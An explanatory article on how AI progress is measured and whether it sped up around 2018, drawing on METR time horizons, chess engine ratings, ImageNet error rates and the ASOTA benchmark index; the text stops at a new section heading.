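# How fast machine intelligence has improved, and whether the pace has accelerated since 2018

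## What it means for machine intelligence to improve faster

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the speed at which machines get better at tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, recognising objects in photographs or writing software. Researchers have built such machines since the 1950s, and they track progress mainly by comparing systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), benchmarks also influence the direction of research, because a record score on an established one brings wide recognition. Comparisons over time usually use frontier models, those that were among the most capable in existence when released.

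By one account, AI improved slowly for several decades and then far faster after about 2018. This account is hard to test because the meaning of "faster" depends on the scale used to measure improvement. There is also little evidence for the 2018 date outside one branch of AI.

### The 2018 date

The best-known case for 2018 concerns only language. That year, in The Gradient, Sebastian Ruder's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* announced a "watershed moment" in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Until then, most NLP systems had started from word vectors, lists of numbers standing for single words, and had learned everything else from scratch for each task. Three new systems (ELMo, ULMFiT and OpenAI's first transformer model) learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being adapted to a task. Ruder reports that word vectors had typically added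 two or three percentage points on tasks with little training data, while ELMo often beat the previous best results by 10 to 20%. The first figure is in percentage points and the second appears to be a relative gain, so they can't be divided to show how much faster progress became. Ruder's title compares the event to 2012, when a deep neural network beat its nearest rival by 41% in ImageNet, an image recognition contest.

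Later writers kept the 2018 date and continued to limit the claim to language. Manning's *Transfer learning with pretrained language models*, a textbook chapter, reports that people often call 2018 "an inflection point" in the history of natural language processing, and refers to Ruder. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) begins its eight-year record of language models with BERT, which Google released in October 2018 and which scored 80.5% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts its "Generative AI Era" a year earlier, in 2017.

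No strong source dates a general acceleration of AI to 2018. AISafety.info's *AI is advancing fast* places the great strides in the 2010s and especially the 2020s, and *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual account as a long preamble followed by a revolution from around 2012. The rival dates are about 2010 to 2012 and 2024. In the earlier period, according to TIME and *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, developers began to train models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power. In 2024, reasoning models arrived, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to Globaia's summary of an assessment of Anthropic for October 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that progress at that one company had about doubled.

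A 2021 chart by Kiela and colleagues, showing how AI systems performed on a series of benchmarks, has probably done as much as any of these dates to promote the idea of a recent take-off. Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI* recounts how scientists and publications used the chart as a quick demonstration that AI was speeding up. Contextual AI says GLUE reached saturation within a year, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. But a test can saturate quickly because models improved fast or because the test was too easy.

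Most of the newer measures cannot show whether progress sped up in 2018, because their records start later and so give no earlier rate for comparison. METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish goes back to 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found a speed-up in 2024 on three measures out of four, fits its trends to data from 2023 onward, with one index extended back to March 2022. The claim that progress was slow for decades and fast in recent years therefore relies on different measures for the two periods, and the switch between them falls close to 2018.

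### Doubling times and acceleration

Reports on AI often state its pace as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year, because a year contains 12/*d* such periods. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, says computing power under Moore's law doubles every 18 months, or grows 60% a year, which matches the formula's result of about 1.6 for 2^(12/18). A doubling time of 7 months gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, one of 4 months gives 8 times, and one of 3.6 months gives about 10 times. After two years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months has grown about 11-fold, and one that doubles every 4 months has grown 64-fold.

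METR's 7-month figure refers to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024, on tasks mainly from software and research engineering.

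Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, as measured on a stated scale. Suppose a model's horizon starts at one minute and doubles every seven months. It grows to 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, adding more minutes each time, so progress measured in minutes keeps accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the same record is a straight line and shows no acceleration. The line would bend upward only if the doubling time got shorter. Epoch AI takes logarithms of METR's horizons before looking for a change of pace, so steady doubling counts as a constant pace.

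People who agree on a scale can still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a 2026 paper, attributes the growth in METR's record to two technologies. On its account, the underlying language models improved exponentially until about 2023, then levelled off as further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning kept the total rising because it improved rapidly, as new technologies commonly do. The apparent exponential would then be two successive bursts of growth, and progress would slow when the second ended.

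### One record, three verdicts on its pace

The apparent pace of improvement can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 1,600 questions, and the best model answers 800, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,500 of them correctly in four successive years.

| Year | Accuracy | Error rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 3 |
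| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25% | 15 |

The same 1,600 answers can show progress slowing, holding steady or accelerating, depending on the measure, even when every figure is correct. Accuracy rises by 25, 12.5 and then 6.25 percentage points, so progress appears to be slowing. The error rate halves every year, so the pace looks steady. The odds of success, the number of right answers for each wrong one, rise by 2, then 4, then 8, so progress appears to be accelerating.

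The odds can also support the opposite conclusion. They grow by a factor of 3 in the first interval, 2.3 in the second and 2.1 in the third. Their natural logarithm, which several statistical scales for AI ability use, therefore rises by 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76, and on that scale progress is slowing again.

In January 2017 Sarah Constantin reviewed performance records in several fields of AI and judged that image recognition was slowing, because the yearly gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk. Within a month, Constantin's *More on progress in image recognition* (2017) withdrew that judgment. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten near the top however fast the errors disappear, and Constantin now preferred the negative logarithm of the error rate. Progress can still slow on that scale. Constantin's earlier post, *Performance trends in AI* (2017), shows that the best error rates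 on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, fell from 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took roughly another fifteen years to reach 0.21%. The second halving took about three times as long as the first, so progress on MNIST slowed by error rate as well as by accuracy.

Percentage points and odds also give different results for recent scores on SWE-bench Verified, but in the other direction. The benchmark tests whether a model can repair real faults in software projects. Kaliaperumal lists best scores of 49% in October 2024, 76.8% in November 2025 and 97% in July 2026. The score rose by a little over two percentage points a month in both periods, while the odds of a successful repair rose about 3.4-fold over the first thirteen months and almost tenfold over the next eight. Kaliaperumal fits a single trend to fourteen results and finds that the odds grow about 5.8-fold a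 year. The fit is loose, and the series mixes companies' own results with independent ones. Small differences in score also change the odds a lot near the ceiling: a move from 96% to 97% raises them from 24 to 32.

Whether improvement looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it, as the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Raising a fixed number to the power of a measure that grows in a straight line produces one that grows exponentially, and taking the logarithm of an exponential measure produces a straight line. Felten's example was the Elo rating in chess, under which a player rated 100 points above another is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. He described an alternative rating, ExpElo, which uses the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference and predicts exactly the same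 results. Chess programs had improved in a straight line by Elo, so they had improved exponentially by ExpElo.

Felten thought Elo the more natural of the two, since chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI and use it to sort human players into classes of equal width. Sami Liedes, a reader, replied that we have only a ranking of players from worse to better, and that any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Constantin's change of mind gives Felten some support, because it followed an argument about what a percentage can show, and the new scale removes a real distortion. Still, although an error rate is a natural way to count errors, halving it may not always mean the same amount of improvement in *seeing*,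 so Liedes's objection still applies there.

### Lewis's argument that AI capability has no interval scale

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, develops that objection into a case against most talk of AI's speed. The argument relies on the distinction in measurement theory between interval and ratio scales. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, one unit stands for the same amount everywhere. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Claims that AI is accelerating or hitting a wall need an interval scale of capability, and claims that it is ten times better need a ratio scale.

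A benchmark score already measures something on a ratio scale, since twenty correct answers are twice as many as ten. But people care about scores as evidence of skill at, say, mathematics or software engineering, and Lewis sees two steps between the score and that skill. The score represents whatever the test measures, which in turn represents what people care about. Even if both links are loose, a higher scorer is probably better. Working out how much better requires links that are close to laws of nature. Such links occasionally exist. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is, with small quibbles, about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But nobody would say that a pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

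The distortion also need not be the same along the scale. An autopilot that steers correctly 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value comes from the last fractions of a percent. A system that made scientific breakthroughs in only a few percent of its attempts would change the world, and further gains would matter less. A ten-point gain on a benchmark can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on the task and the starting score.

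Lewis argues that statistical indices that pool many benchmarks have the same problem, because their intervals come from an assumed curve that converts scores into ability. Time horizons have real units and a real zero, but Lewis argues that treating them as a measure of capability leads to absurd results. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from that one version change was larger than all the progress in the history of AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this example favours the argument. On the 80% horizon, the same step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce such cases, since each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

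*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the same arithmetic and accepts the result that Lewis finds absurd. It converts METR's seven-month doubling into growth of more than 200% a year, describes AI systems as "over three times more capable each year", and projects systems over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The conversion is correct for task length, but the paper's figures do not justify treating task length as a measure of capability.

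### Units with a meaning outside the test

The natural reply to Lewis is that some measures use units that mean something apart from any benchmark. We can define an hour of skilled work, a chance of winning or an arithmetic operation without reference to AI. If progress in those units is real, some statements about its speed should also describe something real.

Winning odds give the clearest case. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a strength, so that a player of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*); Elo is a logarithmic version of this model. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and a strength of zero means always losing. Lewis accepts that this is a true ratio scale and that it measures roughly the right thing for games, since being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it.

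Outside games, the scale measures less than it seems to. Treating a benchmark as an opponent and each question as a match makes the model in the table above 15 times as strong in year 4 as in year 1, but only at answering those questions. Lewis also shows that the odds can misrepresent the size of a gap. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and both apply for a series of jobs. Given that same gap, employers who can detect differences of 1% will choose Alice almost every time, while employers who notice only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. So a model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 programming contests may be only slightly better at programming, if the contests are sensitive enough.

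Human working time is a more reliable measure, at least for rates. Lewis objects that a task has no duration of its own, only a duration for a particular worker. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers at tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's code. But a constant difference in speed doesn't change the doubling time. If slower testers took twice as long on every task, every horizon in the record would double, and the time between doublings would stay the same. Lewis concedes that the choice of testers probably matters little for the general shape of the curve. The claim that the horizon doubles every seven months is therefore more reliable than the claim that a model can do a day's work.

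The defence fails if the multiplier changes over time, and there is some evidence that it does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from models' benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the growth rate would be unaffected, but Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026 because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This evidence covers only four months, and it relies on extrapolated horizons that METR did not measure directly. Still, it shows how measuring progress in hours can fail, since the doubling time may hold for one kind of task and not for another.

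Computing power is a good unit for measuring efficiency. If a new method matches an older model's performance with a tenth of the arithmetic operations, it is ten times as efficient at reaching that performance. Lewis objects to inferring that the new method would produce a model ten times as capable if given the *same* computing power as the old one. The efficiency figure itself also depends on the comparison chosen. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations one by one in small experiments and could account for a factor of less than 10. Their further experiments suggest that some innovations save far more computing power at large scale than at small scale, so the measured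 gain depends on the model size and the older method used as the reference.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad unit for measuring improvement. What customers pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Extrapolating from revenue is no safer than extrapolating from the other measures. One commenter on the essay observed that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

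Lewis does not go so far as to say that all scales are equally good. People can often rank gaps as well as levels. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, although no one can put a number on either. By a similarly rough judgment, AI capability is presumably closer to linear in a benchmark index than in that index raised to the 250th power.

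A sudden change of pace is also more likely than a gradual one to remain visible when the scale changes. Any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so a slope that doubles abruptly on one scale also doubles at that date on the other. A slow upward bend over decades can disappear, since a logarithm can straighten it. This argument assumes that the scale itself doesn't change abruptly at that date, and Lewis suspects that the scales behind the 2024 speed-up did. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which may separate those models more sharply than the older tests did.

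## Chess ratings, solver speeds and other measures that run for decades

Few measures of AI begin well before 2018 and continue in the same units afterwards. Computer chess has a rating for nearly every year from 1984 to 2023, counts of AI papers and patents go back about fifty years, and some kinds of mathematical software have timings from the 1990s onward. Image recognition has one famous series, but it ends in 2017.

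### Grace's study of six fields

For *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected performance records from six fields of computing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Grace wanted to know how fast algorithms improve because a machine intelligence made of software might improve at a similar rate. Measuring this required separating the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware.

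| Field | Main data | Rate of improvement | Part played by algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Solver competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 | Performance up 5–15% a year | Nearly all (similar hardware throughout) |
| Games: chess | Rating lists and earlier estimates | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half |
| Games: Go | Handicap matches and online ratings | About one stone of handicap a year over three decades | About half |
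| Factoring | Largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | A report on scientific computing | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Versions of one solver, 1991–2007 | Speed roughly doubled each year | All (fixed hardware) |
| Machine learning | Speech, parsing, translation and vision tests | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

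The satisfiability competitions provide some of the cleanest data. Each problem is a logical formula, and the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy it or prove that none exist. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. After two years the average problem took 35% less time, or 19% less a year, which is somewhat more than the range in Grace's own summary. The annual reduction nearly tripled, from 13% between 2007 and 2009 to 36% between 2009 and 2011. The organisers had changed the machines by 2011, though Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference. Problems that had taken over 100 seconds sped up by 24% a year, and those that had taken under a second by 9%, so the measured pace depended partly on which problems the organisers chose.

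Overall, Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. For example, if ten years of new hardware make a program 32 times as fast, which is five doublings, better algorithms would add another two and a half to five doublings, or a further factor of about 6 to 32. In linear programming, the search for the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints, software made solvers about 3,300 times as fast over a period in which hardware made them about 1,600 times as fast. These are 11.7 and 10.6 doublings, so the two contributions were nearly equal.

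The range of 50 to 100% is a rough summary of uneven evidence. In simulations of spin systems, which are simple models of magnets, hardware brought a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995, and algorithms brought a further ten-million-fold gain. Algorithms therefore contributed more than twice as many doublings as hardware. But the figure comes from a report that seems to have been written to win support for such simulations, and Grace suspected that its examples were chosen to impress. The solvers that doubled in speed every year had also attracted attention because they improved so fast. Grace thought that even a fair benchmark can exaggerate progress, because researchers work hardest on what they can measure.

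Grace's records show no general acceleration before 2013. Over periods of a few years, chess, Go and factoring advanced fairly steadily. Gains in machine learning were shrinking, at least in percentage points. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences reached 60 to 77% accuracy in 1989 and 90% in 1992, but only reached 93.2% in 2008, although these tests are not strictly comparable. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, believed most vision and language software levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly.

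### Elo ratings and the Swedish chess list

Chess has the longest continuous record of any of these fields. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, where the odds are the ratio of the two players' expected scores and a draw counts as half a point for each. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one, and every 120 points almost exactly doubles the odds.

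Rating differences can also be calculated from results. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports an August 2020 test of a new version of the chess engine against the existing one in 60,000 fast games. The new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, so it took 63% of the points. That is odds of about 1.71 to 1, which gives a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.71), or about 93 points.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another at the slow pace of human tournaments and published their ratings until the end of 2023. The table lists the top-rated program at the end of selected years and the average yearly gain since the previous row.

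| Year | Leading program | Rating | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | – |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 85 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 34 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 60 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 47 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 1 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 | 41 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 96 |
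| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 36 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 4 |

From 1984 to 2017, the top chess program's rating rose by 54 points a year, enough to double the odds of beating a given opponent about every 2.2 years. From 2017 to 2023 it rose by 30 points a year, and more than half of that gain came in 2018 alone. Over the last five years of the list, the gain was 17 points a year. On this record, chess programs improved more slowly after 2018 than before.

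Computers had overtaken people at chess long before this slowdown. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates this to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but a single match is not enough to establish a higher rating.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress from 1984 to 2018 except in 2008, when the gain equalled about four years of progress at the usual rate. SSDF had moved some of its programs to a faster computer with four times as many processor cores, and Grace reports that the average program gained about 120 points as a result. Most of the remaining jump seems to be due to a much better program, Deep Rybka 3, since two other rating lists also jumped at about that time without a change of hardware. The top rating then stayed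 almost level for five years. Progress would therefore have seemed to accelerate dramatically if measured from 2007 to 2009, and to have stopped if measured from 2008 to 2013.

Changes in hardware also bias the comparison across 2018 against the later period. The 1984 leader ran on a 4 MHz processor and the 2017 leader on an eight-core 3.6 GHz one. SSDF kept the eight-core processor for its strongest conventional programs until the list ended, so their later gains came from software alone. Grace's estimates of hardware's contribution were very noisy but consistent with about half of all progress, which leaves roughly 25 points a year for software in the earlier decades. Compared with that, 17 points a year looks like a mild slowdown.

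Even the mild slowdown is uncertain, because the gains are small compared with the measurement error. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) gives the leader a rating of 3586, with a margin of about 30 points either way, and second-placed Stockfish 16 a rating of 3582, with a margin of about 50. The leader's rating had fallen 24 points since the previous list, after about 300 more games.

### Neural-network chess engines

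Neural networks greatly improved the leading chess engines in 2020. Until then, Stockfish had evaluated positions using rules that experts wrote by hand. The version in the 60,000-game test replaced those rules with a small neural network, trained on evaluations of millions of positions and fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The first full release with the network was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) shows a similar gain for another engine, Komodo, whose latest version is rated more than 100 points above the best version without such a network.

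Stockfish had already been improving fast under the old method. Its developers estimated that Stockfish 11, the last release before the change, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost two years earlier to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind neural-network program that had taught itself chess.

Yet the step from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 is worth only 18 points in Sandin's list. The difference seems to come largely from how much time each program has to calculate. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on a single processor at three speeds. The same step is worth 168 points when each side has eight seconds for the whole game plus a fraction of a second per move, 105 points with one minute, and 90 points with about two and a half minutes. From Stockfish 10 (November 2018) to Stockfish 16 (June 2023), the gains at these three speeds are 386, 285 and 228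 points, compared with only 80 in Sandin's list, which uses tournament speed.

Draws probably explain most of this pattern. More thinking time removes the blunders that decide games between strong programs. In the Stockfish team's tests of the neural network, 45% of games ended in a draw when each side had ten seconds and one processor thread, and 61% when each had twenty seconds and eight threads. A draw gives both sides half a point, so a high share of draws pulls the expected scores together and shrinks the difference in rating. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most chess experts believe, Elo gains at slow speeds must eventually shrink towards zero even if the programs keep improving. Chess ratings can therefore saturate in practice, as benchmark scores do, even though they have no formal maximum.

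On fixed hardware, however, gains since 2018 appear faster than in earlier decades. From February 2018 to January 2026, Stockfish gained 59 points a year in Computer Chess Index's eight-second games and 42 in its one-minute games. Both rates are well above the roughly 25 points a year that Grace's estimate implies for software in earlier decades, although those earlier ratings came mostly from slower games. Stockfish's gains were uneven. In one-minute games, it gained 32 points a year from late 2016 to January 2020, then 105 points in under eight months with the neural network, then 42 a year until mid-2023, and only 8 a year from then until January 2026.

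The developers' own figures also suggest that Stockfish improved quickly and then more slowly. In 2021 the Stockfish team put the gain over the previous five years at about 80 points a year. Since then it has announced gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, up to 46 each for Stockfish 17 and 18, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19 in September 2026. Those gains total at most 186 points in nearly four and a half years, or about 42 a year.

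Even on a fixed processor, these recent gains come from more training as well as better algorithms. The developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions and Stockfish 19's on hundreds of billions, many of them evaluated by a stronger neural network. Much of the computing now happens before the game starts, so a test on a fixed machine does not count it.

Pohl (2026), who runs an independent rating list, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 but labels the number "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines so far beyond human strength no longer have realistic human ratings. Each list also has an arbitrary zero point, so Pohl's 3905 and SSDF's 3586 should not be plotted on one curve.

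### ImageNet error rates

Image recognition improved far more abruptly than computer chess, and did so well before 2018. The annual ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its main score was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. The winning entries had the following error rates.

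| Year | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

The 2012 winners also entered a version trained on additional images, which reached 15.3% error. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method they used, described the shock of the winners getting 15% error "when everyone else gets 25%". LeCun stressed that the method was old, and attributed the team's success to running it very efficiently on graphics processors, training on a large dataset and spending eight months trying ways to improve the results.

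In percentage points, the largest gain came in 2012, and the gains mostly shrank afterwards. The error rate halved fastest from 2011 to 2015, about once every 1.4 years. At the pace of 2015 to 2017, a halving would have taken about three years. Some of that slowdown probably reflects saturation, since a winner with 2.25% error had little left to gain. The series shows a clear acceleration in 2012 and a slowdown before the contest closed in 2017, and it has no data after that.

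### The ASOTA index

A single benchmark can no longer measure progress once systems score close to its maximum. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) therefore built an index that can add new benchmarks, called the Aggregate State of the Art in Machine Learning index (ASOTA). It resembles a stock-market index, which continues for decades while companies enter and leave it. The data come from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. They cover 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as image generation on a particular set of bedroom photographs. The first improvements date from 2004, and the number of pairs reached 50 in 2009, the index's base year.

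The index rises whenever someone beats a record. Douglas and Verstyuk measure each improvement as the rise in accuracy, or the fall in error, divided by the old record. They average the day's improvements, giving more weight to benchmarks with more results. They then multiply this average by the number of benchmarks improved that day and divide by the number added to the database in the past year. Each day, they multiply the index by 1 plus the result.

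Suppose two benchmarks improve on a Monday. Benchmark A has 30 results, and its best accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, an improvement of 10%. Benchmark B has 10 results, and its lowest error falls from 20% to 16%, an improvement of 20%. The average improvement, weighted by number of results, is (30 × 10% + 10 × 20%)/40, or 12.5%. If the database has added 50 benchmarks in the past year, the index grows by 12.5% × 2/50, or 0.5%. On Tuesday only A improves, from 55% to 66%, a gain of 20%, so the index grows by 20% × 1/50, or 0.4%. An index that stood at 100 on Sunday is at 100.5 on Monday and about 100.9 on Tuesday.

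Without the division by 50, the number of benchmarks, the same two days would take the index from 100 to 135, as if the whole field had advanced by a third, when only two tests had improved. Douglas and Verstyuk also calculated versions without this adjustment and versions that divide by the number of benchmarks ever added. They preferred to count only benchmarks added in the past year so that obsolete tests would not keep slowing the index's growth.

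This choice makes the measured pace depend on how fast researchers create benchmarks. If the database had added 100 benchmarks in the past year instead of 50, the same improvements on A and B would have raised the index by half as much. The index would start to grow twice as fast if researchers kept breaking records at a steady rate but published half as many new benchmarks. Anyone interpreting a change in ASOTA's growth as a change in the pace of AI would first need to rule out a change in the rate of new benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk say the index also captures the arrival of new benchmarks, but under their formula a new benchmark's first score has no earlier record to beat, so its main immediate effect is to increase the divisor.

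New tests still help the index in the long run because they give it room to grow. A benchmark score that starts at 50% can at most double, and it contributes less to the index's growth as it approaches 100%. A new benchmark with a low starting score allows large percentage gains again, so the index can keep rising exponentially even though every test in it has a ceiling. But the new tests are often harder or just different, and a 10% gain on any of them counts as the same amount of progress.

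The formula also gives different values for the same result depending on whether researchers report accuracy or error. If a program's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the formula records an improvement of 5.6%. If the same result is reported as a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, it records an improvement of 50%. A shift in the mix of accuracy and error scores could therefore change the slope even if the programs stayed the same.

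The weighting gives more influence to popular benchmarks. This helps in one way, because a record on a test that many groups have tried is better evidence than a record on one that almost nobody uses. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 pairs have ten or more results. But researchers also concentrate their effort on popular tests, so the weighting strengthens the bias Grace described, toward whatever people are already trying to improve.

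### Doubling times and the compute exponent of 0.2

Douglas and Verstyuk compare ASOTA with five other measures: yearly numbers of AI papers and patents, chess ratings, and results on one language benchmark and on ImageNet. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, or 7% growth a year. Chess and the two benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, or 26 to 32% growth a year. For chess, the quantity that doubled is the odds of winning. This roughly agrees with the Swedish list, since a gain of 50 points a year doubles the odds every 2.4 years.

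To explain these rates, Douglas and Verstyuk borrow a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *Y* is the output of AI research, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of researchers, and *A* covers everything else that affects productivity. They estimate *K* from American investment in computers, the falling price of computation and the rate at which old machines wear out or become obsolete. For *L* they use the number of Americans employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. Both measures cover much more than AI, but this doesn't matter as long as AI's share of each stays constant.

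The exponent of 0.2 sets how strongly output responds to computing power. With the number of researchers fixed, ten times as much computing power raises output by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponent on income shares in American research and development rather than fitting it to the history of AI. In the economic theory behind the formula, the exponent on labour equals the share of an industry's income that goes to its workers. Workers in that sector received about 80% in 2017, which leaves 20% for capital. Across the whole American economy, capital's share is about 45%.

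The model can account for the ten-year doubling in papers and patents. Computing power doubles about every two years, so it grows about 32-fold in ten. The model gives computing power an exponent of 0.2, so output doubles (32^0.2 = 2). This matches the relation in Douglas and Verstyuk's abstract, where output takes five times as long to double as computing power does. But this calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers, which the full model includes with a much larger exponent of 0.8. If their number grew by 3% a year, output would double in about seven and a half years.

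Douglas and Verstyuk see further support in scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as developers use more computing power to train it. Their exponents are roughly 0.05 to 0.15, not far from the production function's 0.2. The resemblance is suggestive, but a scaling law describes one kind of model on one task, while the production function describes a whole field in which researchers keep inventing new kinds. Douglas and Verstyuk say it isn't clear that the two exponents should match.

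The model fits less well on the measures that matter most for the speed of AI. It predicts a doubling about every ten years, so it cannot explain benchmark measures that double every 2.5 to 3 years. Part of the gap may come from the units. Papers can simply be counted, but a chess rating has to be converted into something that can double. Douglas and Verstyuk divide Elo by 400, which amounts to using the odds of winning. If they had used the fourth root of the odds, the same chess record would double about every ten years, as the model predicts. ImageNet accuracy also has to be converted, because a score that starts at 72% can never double, and its doubling time depends on the conversion chosen.

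Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that AI has grown exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods. They add that even the "AI winters", the slumps in funding and confidence of the late 1970s and late 1980s, do not stand out from the trend. However, they use only one observation per decade before 2000, so a five-year stall between two observations would leave almost no trace. For the same reason, their finding of constant growth before 2000 applies only to averages over decades.

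Douglas and Verstyuk do find faster growth in recent years. Patents doubled every ten years over the whole period, but since 2012 they have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures. ASOTA and the scores on individual benchmarks have also risen faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of the world's computing power has been growing, though they assumed it was constant. As a rough indicator, they compare the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, with American investment in computer equipment. The ratio was 1% in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

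This explanation works well for the benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. With an exponent of 0.2, output should then double every 2.5 years, which matches ASOTA. The explanation does not work for chess, where the odds had been doubling at that rate since the 1980s, when computing power grew far more slowly. It also does not support an acceleration in 2018, because both the estimate of training compute and the change in patents indicate that faster growth began at the start of the 2010s. The fit for ASOTA uses only fourteen yearly observations, about five of them from 2018 or later, which is too few to distinguish a new change of pace from the one that began several years earlier.

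## How benchmarks saturate and why scores from different years are hard to compare

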